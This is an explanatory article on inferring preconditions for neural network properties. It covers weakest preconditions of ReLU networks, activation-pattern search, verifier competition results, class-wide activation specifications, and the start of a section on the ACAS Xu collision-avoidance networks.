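# Inferring the input conditions under which a neural network property holds

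## What a precondition of a neural network is and how it is judged

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training on examples, not from written instructions. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each thing the image might show. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove facts about such functions. Usually, an engineer first picks a region of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph, then uses a program to try to prove that the network answers correctly for all of them.

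In the reverse task, the engineer states what the network must output and looks for input conditions that guarantee it. This is useful partly because trained networks come without a specification. For example, nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a handwritten 5. The engineer can instead look for a condition on the pixels that guarantees the network answers 5. That condition can then stand in for the missing specification on at least some inputs.

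### A network small enough to work by hand

Most of this work concerns feed-forward networks with ReLU neurons. In a feed-forward network, values pass through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result, z. For a ReLU (rectified linear unit), that function is max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is above zero and off otherwise. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score, called the top class.

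Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example with two inputs, four neurons and two scores:

$v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$

$v_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5v_1 - 0.2v_2)$ and $v_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5v_1 + 0.1v_2)$

$y_1 = v_3 - v_4$ and $y_2 = v_4 - v_3$

On the input (1, −1), the first two neurons output 2 and 0, the next two output 1 and 0, and the scores are 1 and −1, so the top class is class 1.

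Once we know which of the four neurons are on, we can replace each ReLU with the identity or zero, so the scores are linear functions of the inputs. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into flat-sided regions, one for each combination of on and off neurons that occurs, and is linear inside each. The regions are convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points in a region stays inside it.

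### Preconditions, and the weakest one

The terms "precondition" and "postcondition" come from proofs about ordinary programs, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) applies them to networks. The postcondition is the behaviour required of the output, for example that the top class is 5. The precondition is a condition on the input that is meant to guarantee the postcondition. A precondition is sound if every input that satisfies it produces an output that satisfies the postcondition.

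Many preconditions can be sound for the same postcondition. Tony Hoare's earlier logic of programs required preconditions only to be sufficient. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, wanted a condition that was also necessary. He called it the weakest precondition, the one that allows the most starting states, and gave rules for computing it backwards from the postcondition. For an assignment, the rule is substitution. Suppose m must end up as the larger of x and y, and the program is "set m to x". Replacing m with x in the requirement leaves x ≥ y, which is the weakest precondition. For two statements in a row, the weakest precondition of the second becomes the postcondition of the first. For an if-statement, at least one branch's condition must be true, and every branch whose condition is true must lead to the postcondition.

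A ReLU neuron is itself an if-statement (if the sum is positive, pass it on; otherwise output zero), so the same reasoning works on networks. Take the postcondition that class 1 wins in the small network, $y_1 > y_2$. The two scores are opposites, so class 1 wins exactly when $v_3 > v_4$. The weights never let $v_3$ and $v_4$ be on together, so this happens exactly when $v_3$ is on, which means $v_1 > 0.4v_2$. Now there are two cases:

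- If $v_2$ is off, then $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and the requirement becomes $x_1 > x_2$.
- If $v_2$ is on, the requirement works out as $3x_1 > 7x_2$.

Each case describes a wedge of the plane. Here the two wedges happen to join into one, so the weakest precondition is "$x_1 > x_2$ and $3x_1 > 7x_2$".

Gopinath and colleagues derive a narrower condition from the same network, which requires that $v_1$ is on and $v_2$ is off. This condition is sound but captures only the first wedge, 90 of the full 158 degrees. Its coverage, the share of the weakest precondition that it captures, is therefore about 57% on any disc around the origin.

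*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) defines the weakest precondition as the set $\{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}$, where $f$ is the network, $X$ the inputs under consideration and $Y$ the acceptable outputs. This set, also called the preimage of $Y$, exists for every network because its definition needs only $f$, $X$ and $Y$. The choice of $X$ matters because a network also produces outputs for inputs where no one needs a guarantee. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a network that predicts cancer from a patient's age and family history, which will also produce a prediction for a 1,000-year-old with 110% of the immediate family dead of cancer.

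The weakest precondition can be hard to write down explicitly. For a ReLU network and a flat-sided, convex $Y$, it is a union of finitely many convex pieces, but the number of pieces can be enormous. Each neuron can at most double the number of regions, so a network with $N$ neurons has at most $2^N$ regions, a bound that *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (2020) derives. For 300 neurons, the bound is about $10^{90}$. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a four-neuron network with 13 of the 16 possible regions.

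Real networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, both before and during training, as *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) describes. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a parallel algorithm that can list every region for networks of thousands of neurons, though most modern networks are larger. So the computation is feasible in some cases, but nobody can take in a list of a million regions, even though it is exact. If the inputs are small 784-pixel images, each inequality in the list can have 784 coefficients. Sotoudeh and Thakur got a readable answer for an aircraft collision-avoidance network by freezing all its inputs except the position of the other aircraft. The weakest precondition of each manoeuvre then became a coloured area on a flat map, which took seconds to compute.

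### Checking a region that someone supplies

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a precondition and a postcondition and tries to determine whether the precondition guarantees the postcondition. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers look for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. If the verifier finds one, it returns it, and if it can show that none exists, it has a proof. It may also run out of time or return "unknown".

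Fast verifiers can return "unknown" because they use approximations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. A network takes two inputs, each between −1 and 1, computes their sum and their difference, and adds the two results. The output is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the range of each intermediate value finds that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2. It doesn't account for their dependence on the same inputs, so it concludes that the output lies between −4 and 4. If the postcondition is that the output is below 3, the method cannot confirm it, although it is true. A slower verifier splits the problem, for instance by whether a particular neuron is on or off, and tries again on each part. Given enough time, this always reaches an answer, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU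 networks, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

Finding a precondition is harder than checking one. A search requires a criterion for choosing among many acceptable answers, whereas a check has only one right answer. Many search methods also call a verifier repeatedly, so they are subject to its limits.

Those limits have shifted considerably. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 instances, each with its own time limit and a precondition already written. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

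| Task | Kind of network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | fully connected, with shortcut links | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classification | fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 images | convolutional, with shortcut links | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
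| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | convolutional | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-10 images | small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional, with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |

Some of the collision-avoidance properties took days when researchers first tried them, and some runs never finished. In 2026, the time limit was 116 seconds per property. The table also shows that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, since every instance was settled for the largest network but not for transformers two thousand times smaller. For the traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples for 36 instances and proved no properties. The winner settled 38 of 60 instances from image classifiers trained to resist small changes, a set that its proposer had stocked with hard cases.

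The difficulty of verifying a precondition depends as much on the size of the input region as on the network. One image benchmark tests whether the network's answer stays the same under camera movements of around a hundred-thousandth of a metre. The safety-certificate benchmark covers every state the system can be in, but its networks have at most six inputs. Inferred preconditions can be much larger than the small boxes around single images that dominate the vision benchmarks, so the success on VGG-16 is little evidence that a verifier could prove a broad condition on a network of that size.

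A verifier is software, so its report that a property is proved can also be wrong. The competition gave 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the worst tool gave 955, which its developer attributed partly to a late bug. False proofs are hard to catch when no one knows whether the property holds. On the vision transformers, a tool that placed tenth overall received credit for proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. The proposers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, so an unsound tool was unlikely to be caught there.

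Large language models are well outside this range. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. A verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one, so a proof needs a set of inputs with some structure to exploit.

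### Learning a candidate from data

Candidates for a verifier to check are often learned from labelled examples, commonly with a decision tree. Each example has several features and a label. The learning algorithm tries every yes-or-no question about a single feature, such as "is this neuron on?" or "is this input above 0.5?", and keeps the one that separates the labels best. A common measure of this is Gini impurity, which equals 2p(1 − p) when a share p of a group is labelled "yes". It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. The algorithm then repeats the procedure within each group until the groups are pure or too small to divide. Each path from the first question to a final group is an if-then rule.

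The four-neuron network shows how a decision tree can find a simple rule that fits the data but is false. The data are the eight inputs (±3, ±1) and (±1, ±3), each labeled by whether class 1 wins, which it does on four of them. Splitting on whether $v_2$ is on leaves two evenly mixed groups, with impurity 0.5. Splitting on whether $v_1$ is on separates the labels perfectly, so the tree stops there with the rule "if $v_1$ is on, class 1 wins". The rule's support, which is the number or share of data points that satisfy its precondition, is four out of eight. But the rule fails on the input (4, 3), where $v_1$ is on and the scores are −0.2 and 0.2, so class 2 wins. A verifier would return a counterexample like this one. Adding the requirement that $v_2$ is off makes the rule sound and cuts its support to two.

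Gopinath and colleagues learn rules over neurons in this way and then pass them to a verifier. When a proof takes too much computation, they suggest testing the rule on data kept out of the training set, which gives some confidence that the rule holds but doesn't guarantee it.

Guessing a property from runs and then checking it was done for ordinary programs before neural networks. Around 2000, Michael Ernst and colleagues built Daikon, which records the values of a program's variables over many test runs and reports likely invariants, the relations between variables that held every time. A programmer or a prover then has to decide which of them are true in general.

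### From a component to a system

A second source in software engineering is work on programs made of parts. In 2002 Dimitra Giannakopoulou, Corina Păsăreanu and Howard Barringer published a method for generating the assumption that a component needs its surroundings to satisfy. The method is used in a style of proof called assume-guarantee reasoning. Its basic rule is that if one part of a system behaves well whenever assumption A holds, and the rest of the system ensures A, then the whole system behaves well.

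Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply the rule to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The controller and the physics of the aircraft form one part, and the camera and vision network form the other. The researchers adapt the earlier method to compute the weakest assumption, which allows every vision network that would keep the aircraft safe. The first premise then holds by construction. The second premise is that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible to prove, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather exactly, so they propose to monitor the network's outputs during operation instead.

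### Where a condition can live, and three tests for it

The examples so far state their conditions in different terms. The most direct option is to state them in terms of the inputs. An input property is a precondition that describes a convex region of the input space. Gopinath and colleagues obtain such properties from activation patterns, which fix some neurons as on or off and leave the rest free. If a pattern also fixes every neuron that feeds into the ones it mentions, each entry becomes one linear inequality on the inputs, and together the inequalities define a convex region. But these regions often have tiny support, sometimes little more than the input that the search started from.

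A layer property states its condition over the neurons of one hidden layer and can cover many such regions. In the four-neuron network, "$v_3$ is on" captures the entire weakest precondition, including both wedges. Layer properties are harder to interpret, because hidden neurons have no labels.

Other conditions don't refer to the network's internals. Some limit its errors, for example by requiring that its estimate of the aircraft's position never be wrong in certain ways. Others describe the environment, such as light or fog. These are stated in terms a pilot or regulator already understands, but relating them to pixels requires a model of how scenes turn into images.

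Three tests can be used to compare conditions across these spaces. The first is whether people can read the condition and tell which situations it describes. A convex or short condition can still fail this test. A single inequality over hundreds of pixels is convex, but a person cannot tell from it which images it covers. "All inputs on which the network outputs 5" is short and exact, but it gives no information beyond the network itself.

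The second test is whether anyone can check the condition. A verifier's proof of soundness is the strongest check, and a low error rate on held-out data is a weaker substitute. Someone may also need to check whether the condition holds while the system is running. Neuron states are easy to read at that point, but the network's error is not. Measuring the error requires the aircraft's true position, and the aircraft carries a vision network because it doesn't have that information.

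The third test is completeness, or how much of the weakest precondition the condition covers. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that the empty set is a sound precondition for anything, but it is worthless because it covers no inputs. Coverage is hard to measure when the weakest precondition is unknown, so researchers often report support on a dataset instead, which can differ a good deal from coverage. The sound rule for the four-neuron network has a support of two in eight, yet covers two of the four points where class 1 wins, and 57% of the area.

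"Complete" has an unrelated meaning when it describes a verifier. Given enough time, a complete verifier always decides whether a property holds, while an incomplete one may return "unknown". A precondition proved by a complete verifier can still cover almost nothing, and incomplete verifiers can sometimes prove one that covers nearly everything.

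## Removing constraints from an activation pattern until the proof fails

One way to find a precondition is to start with a narrow one under which the property is easy to prove, then weaken it while a verifier can still prove the property. Gopinath and colleagues do this with activation patterns. They take one input on which the network behaves as required, record each neuron's on or off state as a constraint, and remove constraints until the proof fails. The remaining pattern sometimes covers thousands of other inputs and sometimes none.

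### Why fixing every earlier neuron gives a convex region

The procedure starts with the input's activation signature, the pattern that fixes every neuron to its state on that input. The signature is closed, meaning that for every neuron it fixes, it also fixes all the neurons that feed into that neuron. Gopinath and colleagues, who use this term, prove that the inputs satisfying a closed pattern form a convex region.

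The proof goes layer by layer. A first-layer neuron applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs, $w \cdot x + b$. If the pattern fixes this neuron as on, the inputs must satisfy $w \cdot x + b > 0$, and the neuron's output equals that sum. If the pattern fixes it as off, the inputs must satisfy $w \cdot x + b \le 0$, and the output is zero. In both cases the pattern adds one linear inequality, and the output is linear in the inputs throughout the region. A second-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of these outputs, which is also linear in the inputs, so the same argument applies to it and to every later layer. A closed pattern over k neurons therefore amounts to k linear inequalities on the inputs. Each inequality defines a half-space, and an intersection of half-spaces is convex.

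The argument fails if the pattern constrains a neuron but not every neuron that feeds into it. In the four-neuron network of the previous section, the pattern "$v_3$ is off" constrains neither $v_1$ nor $v_2$. The inputs (4, 2) and (−2, −2) both turn $v_3$ off, but their midpoint (1, 0) turns it on, so the region isn't convex. The formula for $v_3$ in terms of the inputs changes with the states of $v_1$ and $v_2$, so no single linear inequality can describe the region.

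Convexity is useful mainly because it allows linear programming, a fast standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Linear programming can find the extreme points of a convex region, or a large box inside it. It also means the first proof needs little computation, because the network is linear on the region of a full signature and the verifier doesn't have to split the problem into cases.

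### Freeing whole layers, then single neurons

Ideally, the search would find the closed pattern with the fewest constraints, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Gopinath and colleagues use a greedy method instead:

1. Ask the verifier whether the signature alone guarantees the postcondition. If it doesn't, stop, and return the signature together with the postcondition rewritten as a condition on the inputs.
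2. If it does, free every neuron in the last hidden layer and ask again. As long as the proof succeeds, move back one layer and repeat.
3. When freeing a layer makes the proof fail, restore that layer, which is called the critical layer.
4. Free the neurons of the critical layer one at a time, and restore any whose removal makes the proof fail.

Working backwards keeps the pattern closed, because no remaining neuron depends on one that is already free. The method needs at most n + m verifier calls, where n is the number of layers and m is the number of neurons in the largest one. (The published pseudocode ends its loop before it reaches layer 1, but the worked example in the same paper finds its critical layer there, so the loop should include it.)

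The result is minimal among closed patterns, meaning that no constraint can be dropped without either losing the proof or leaving the pattern open. A single pass through the critical layer is enough to reach a minimal pattern. Freeing neurons only enlarges the region, so a neuron that was necessary early in the pass is still necessary at the end. But visiting the neurons in a different order can produce a different minimal pattern.

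The fallback in step 1 matters when the postcondition holds in only part of a linear region. Suppose the small network must satisfy $y_1 > 1$, and the search starts from (2, −2), where $y_1$ is 2. The signature doesn't guarantee $y_1 > 1$, since (1, −1) has the same signature and gives $y_1 = 1$. On this signature $y_1 = 0.5(x_1 - x_2)$, so the method returns the signature plus the inequality $x_1 - x_2 > 2$. This works for any convex postcondition, including "the top class is c", which requires only that the score for c be greater than each of the others.

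Some verifier calls also take longer than others. The verifier doesn't have to split on neurons that the pattern fixes, so the check gets harder as the pattern gets weaker. Proofs for the weakest patterns are the most valuable because they cover the most inputs, but they tend to be the most likely to time out.

### Two runs on the small network

Take the postcondition that class 1 wins, and start from (1, −1). Its signature is "$v_1$ on, $v_2$ off, $v_3$ on, $v_4$ off".

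The first call proves that the signature guarantees the postcondition, and the second proves that $v_3$ and $v_4$ can be free. The third call also frees the first layer, which leaves no constraints, and the verifier finds a counterexample such as (4, 3), so the first layer is critical. Freeing $v_1$ alone fails because (−3, 1) then satisfies the pattern and gives a tie at zero. Freeing $v_2$ alone fails on (4, 3). After five calls the method returns "$v_1$ on, $v_2$ off". Gopinath and colleagues count the input and output as layers, so their bound here is 4 + 2 = 6.

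By the theorem, this pattern holds exactly when $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. These inequalities describe the first of the two wedges where the network predicts class 1.

The procedure can also start from (1, 0), where class 1 wins too. Here $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are on and $v_4$ is off. Freeing the second layer immediately makes the proof fail, again on (4, 3), so this time the second layer is critical. Freeing $v_3$ fails on (2, 1), where the scores are tied, but freeing $v_4$ succeeds. The resulting pattern, "$v_1$ on, $v_2$ on, $v_3$ on", describes the second wedge, where $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $3x_1 > 7x_2$.

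The first run therefore finds only 57% of the preimage, even though its verifier is exact and its pattern is minimal. A second run finds the rest on this network, but nobody knows in advance how many runs a larger network would need.

### Support on handwritten digits

Gopinath and colleagues also ran the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Their network had ten layers of ten neurons, which is tiny for this task, but it was small enough for Reluplex, an early verifier. They list 22 input properties, covering every digit except 7. The support of these properties runs from 1 image to 3,904:

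| Network's answer | Neurons that the pattern fixes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | all of layer 1, one in layer 2 | 3,904 |
| 0 | all of layer 1, eight in layer 2 | 2,010 |
| 2 | all of layer 1, six in layer 2 | 1,338 |
| 1 | all of layer 1, six in layer 2 | 2 |
| 2 | all of layer 1, one in layer 2 | 4 |
| 5 | all of layers 1–5, two in layer 6 | 1 |
| 9 | all 100 neurons | 1 |

The best of these is impressive because its single convex region contains roughly two-thirds as many images as there are 6s in MNIST, where each digit makes up about a tenth of the images. But half of the 22 properties have a support of 19 or less. In the last row, the method could not free any neurons, and the pattern covers only the image it started from.

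The number of constraints in a pattern is a poor predictor of its support. Two of the patterns each fix eleven neurons, but one covers 3,904 images and the other covers 4. Support depends much more on which neurons are fixed and whether the starting image is typical of its digit.

There is some reason to be cautious about the counts, because the same results include layer properties for 0 and 1 with supports of 19,962 and 18,735, around three times the number of training images of either digit. Either the network answers 0 and 1 far too often, or these patterns have exceptions, or the counts cover something other than the training images.

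Failed proofs were also useful because the verifier returned an image that looked much like a training image and followed the same activation pattern, but that the network classified differently.

### Boxes and minimal assignments

A precondition of this kind is exact and convex, but very hard to read. For example, the pattern with a support of 3,904 consists of eleven inequalities, each with up to 784 coefficients. Gopinath and colleagues describe two ways to turn such a region into something people can inspect.

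The first is an under-approximation box, which gives every input a range such that any combination of values within the ranges stays inside the region. The region is a sound precondition, so the box is too. An inequality holds throughout the box if it holds when each variable is set to the end of its range that makes the inequality hardest to satisfy. For example, $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ holds throughout a box if the lowest $x_1$ is greater than the highest $x_2$. These conditions are linear in the ends of the ranges, so linear programming can look for the box with the greatest total width.

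A box can leave out much of the region. Suppose both inputs of the small network lie between −3 and 3. The first run's wedge is then a triangle with an area of 9, and the largest box that fits has $x_1$ between −1.5 and 1.5 and $x_2$ between −3 and −1.5. It covers half the triangle and 29% of the preimage within the square. Total width is also a questionable objective, because the box that maximizes it in this triangle is flat, with $x_2$ fixed at −3 and $x_1$ ranging from −3 to 3. Gopinath and colleagues also ask that each box include as many of the supporting inputs as possible, which can help avoid flat boxes.

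Boxes work best with few inputs. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, one box says that the network answers "clear of conflict" when the following hold:

- the other aircraft is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, at an angle of 1.684 to 2.513 radians
- its heading is −2.83 radians and its speed is 300 feet per second
- the drone's own speed is between 414 and 507 feet per second.

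An engineer can read these ranges and judge whether they make sense, and experts on the system confirmed properties obtained this way. Two of the five ranges are single values, though, so this box is also flat.

For images, a box is a range for every pixel, and the researchers display it by drawing the images at its minimum and maximum values. They did this for a 1 that the network had mistaken for a 2, which gave them more mistakes like it that developers could use for retraining. The pictures help people see what kind of image the region contains, but they don't provide a condition that could be written into a specification.

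The second aid, a minimal assignment, fixes some inputs at their values in one example and lets the others vary. The method frees inputs one at a time for as long as the verifier can prove that the property still holds. On the aircraft network, it found that both speeds were irrelevant if the distance was 48,608 feet, the angle −3.14 and the heading −2.83. The experts considered this finding valid and new. The assignment is very easy to read, but it covers only situations that match all three numbers exactly.

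Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, raise this objection to all minimal assignments, because fixing any continuous input to one value leaves a region with no volume. They also object that assignments and boxes constrain each input separately, so neither can express a relation between two inputs, such as age and cholesterol in a network that predicts heart attacks. They instead start from a proof that one example cannot belong to another class, and use Craig interpolation to extract from it a formula over the inputs alone that covers the example and is sound by construction.

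They compared the approaches on a heart-attack network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons:

| Method | Inputs no longer fixed to one value | Inequalities or equalities | Verifier or solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal assignment | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Minimal assignment widened into ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Interpolation is faster and lets every input vary, but its formulas are five or six times as long. Simplifying them as far as possible cut one version from 51 terms to about 4, but took 17 seconds per example. For a digit network with 200 hidden neurons, the formulas had 209 terms, and even a lighter simplification timed out. The regions found by interpolation overlapped with the widened assignments, but neither contained the other.

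Other recent work still looks for a minimal assignment but changes the search. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) lets the unconstrained inputs vary only within a set distance of their original values, which makes each proof easier but the guarantee narrower. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) and *FAME* (2026) remove constraints from inputs in groups or by binary search, which avoids a separate verifier call for every pixel.

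### One pattern for a whole class

The methods so far start from a single example, and the MNIST results show how much can depend on the choice of example. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) instead use all of a class's training images to build a neural activation pattern, which they propose as a specification for the class. For each neuron, they compute the share of these images that turn it on. The pattern fixes the neuron as on if the share is at least δ, fixes it as off if the share is at most 1 − δ, and otherwise leaves it free. The pattern can fix a neuron without fixing the ones that feed into it, so its region doesn't have to be convex.

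The motivation is a weakness in the usual kind of verification, which proves that the network's answer is stable only on a small neighbourhood around each training image. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the largest change in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by considerably more than that in at least one pixel. Larger neighbourhoods don't solve the problem, even with a faster verifier, because at a distance of 0.2 they can already contain images that the network gets wrong. As a result, neighbourhoods of the training images covered none of the test images.

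For the digit 1, the choice of δ had the following effect on the 10,000 test images, of which 1,135 show a 1:

| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold δ makes the pattern stricter, because more neurons qualify and an image has to match all of them. At 0.99, each neuron can have exceptions among up to 1% of the training images, and these add up over hundreds of neurons.

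At δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern for 1 as 1, anywhere in the input space. This pattern covers 84% of the test images of 1. At δ = 1, the network does not classify every input that follows the pattern as 1, even within a distance of 0.2 from one particular image.

This is much broader than a neighbourhood proof, but it guarantees only that the network classifies the image as 1, not that the image shows a 1. For some other digits, up to four test images with a different label followed the digit's pattern at δ = 0.99. Geng and colleagues also prove that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. This is weaker than soundness, because an input that followed two sound patterns would need to have two top classes.

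When an activation pattern alone doesn't guarantee the network's answer, it can be combined with a neighbourhood around an input, so that the proof covers only the inputs in both. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this worked for three of seven images at ten times the usual distance. Each of those proofs ruled out only one of the nine possible wrong answers.

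### Finding out which neurons the proof needs

A class pattern for MNIST fixes the states of more than 700 neurons, but the counting procedure doesn't check whether the proof depends on each one. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove the neurons that the proof doesn't need from the pattern.

Their basic algorithm, Coarsen, applies the neuron-by-neuron step of Gopinath and colleagues to the whole network. It first checks that the class pattern is sound. Then it removes each neuron's constraint in turn, restoring it if the proof fails. The pattern doesn't have to stay closed, so there is no critical layer, and the number of verifier calls grows with the number of neurons in the pattern.

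StochCoarsen makes fewer verifier calls by freeing many neurons at once. In each round, it keeps each neuron of the current pattern with probability θ and frees the rest. If the verifier can prove the property for the smaller pattern, the next round starts from that pattern. If it can't, the algorithm draws another sample from the current one. If s neurons are necessary, a round keeps all of them with probability $\theta^s$, so a low θ almost always fails, while a high θ frees very few neurons. The researchers set $\theta = e^{-1/s}$, which makes a round succeed with probability 1/e, or about 37%. Since s is unknown, the algorithm lowers θ after a success and raises it after a failure.

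A third algorithm, OptAdvPrune, replaces most of the proofs by generating adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the network gets wrong. It compares each example's neuron states with the class pattern and keeps the neurons that differ, because constraining them may exclude the example. The verifier then only has to check the resulting pattern.

The test column below gives the share of the class's test data that follows each proved pattern:

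| Network and class | Algorithm | Neurons fixed | Verifier calls | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, class 0 | starting pattern | 102 | 1 | 81.4% |
| | Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.3% |
| | StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.3% |
| | OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89.4% |
| MNIST, digit 0 | starting pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| | Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| | StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| | OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |
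| MNIST, digit 1 | starting pattern | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
| | Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |
| | StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
| | OptAdvPrune | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |

The breast-cancer network has four layers of 32 neurons, and the MNIST network has four layers of 256. Coarsen removed about two-thirds of the constraints for the breast-cancer network and a third for the MNIST network. The patterns now cover much more test data, and on MNIST a single proved pattern covers nearly every unseen image of a digit. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the 2022 paper reported 84% for the digit 1 from what seems to be the same starting pattern. A longer version, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), also prints identical rows for several digits, probably because of a copying error, so its appendix results for the digits are hard to rely on.

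StochCoarsen does make fewer calls than Coarsen, but its theorem doesn't explain why. Under the theorem, the number of calls is on the order of s log N for a network of N neurons, which is small when s is small. With s = 480, the recommended θ is about 0.998, and a round would free only one or two neurons. The actual run freed 219 neurons in 33 calls, so it must have tried to free far more neurons per round than that. It also stopped with a larger pattern than Coarsen's.

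Geng and colleagues also estimate that the MNIST regions grew by a factor of a million to a billion. They start from a central training image, move each pixel up and down until the image leaves the region, and multiply the resulting ranges. Because the product includes 784 pixels, a billionfold increase in volume corresponds to ranges that are on average only 2.7% wider, so the share of test data is a more informative measure.

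These proofs do not extend to large networks. The researchers could estimate patterns with OptAdvPrune for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers before the output, but could not prove them. The estimated patterns rejected every adversarial example in a test that used 100 per image. This is encouraging, but the test used the same two kinds of attack that had been used to produce the patterns, and each pattern covered only about 40% of its class's training images.

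### Why a minimal pattern is not the weakest precondition

A pattern is minimal if freeing any more of its neurons would make it unsound, but a very different pattern may still cover more. In the small network, "$v_1$ on, $v_2$ off" and "$v_3$ on" are both minimal. Only the second covers the whole preimage, and removing constraints from the first can't produce it. Minimal patterns can also differ in size, and which one a greedy algorithm returns depends on its starting point and the order in which it removes constraints.

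Geng and colleagues also limit each verifier call to five minutes and keep the neuron if time runs out. Some of the 480 neurons in the pattern for 0 may therefore remain only because a proof was slow, in which case a better verifier would produce a wider pattern from the same network.

The weakest precondition may not correspond to any pattern, so even a perfect search over patterns can miss it. On the small network, the only sound patterns for the postcondition $y_1 > 1$ are ones that no input satisfies. The network has no added constants, so dividing an input by a large enough number leaves every neuron in the same state but brings $y_1$ below 1. In larger classifiers, the boundary between two answers can likewise run through a region where no neuron changes state. A pattern must then exclude the whole region or be combined with another inequality.

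The MNIST test figures don't measure how much of the preimage a pattern leaves out, because they count only realistic images and the full preimage is unknown. The aircraft network's coverage can be measured directly. With three of its five inputs fixed, the situations in which its output is a weak left turn form an irregular region on a two-dimensional plot, and the area of a proved pattern can be compared with the area of that region. Geng and colleagues report that coarsening raised the share covered from 21% to 54%. The 2024 version gives 26% and 32% for the same advisory and the same type of encounter. Even at 54% coverage, 46% of the preimage lies outside the pattern, slightly more than in the first run on the four-neuron network.

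## Decision trees over neurons in an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The search in the previous section starts from one input and calls a verifier each time it tries to free a layer or a neuron. Gopinath and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation. It learns patterns from many thousands of inputs at once and calls the verifier only at the end. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Their best pattern covers more than a quarter of the data, but it turned out to have exceptions, and they don't report how much the repaired version covers.

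### The ACAS Xu networks

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that alerts pilots to possible collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed a newer family of such systems, ACAS X, which includes ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

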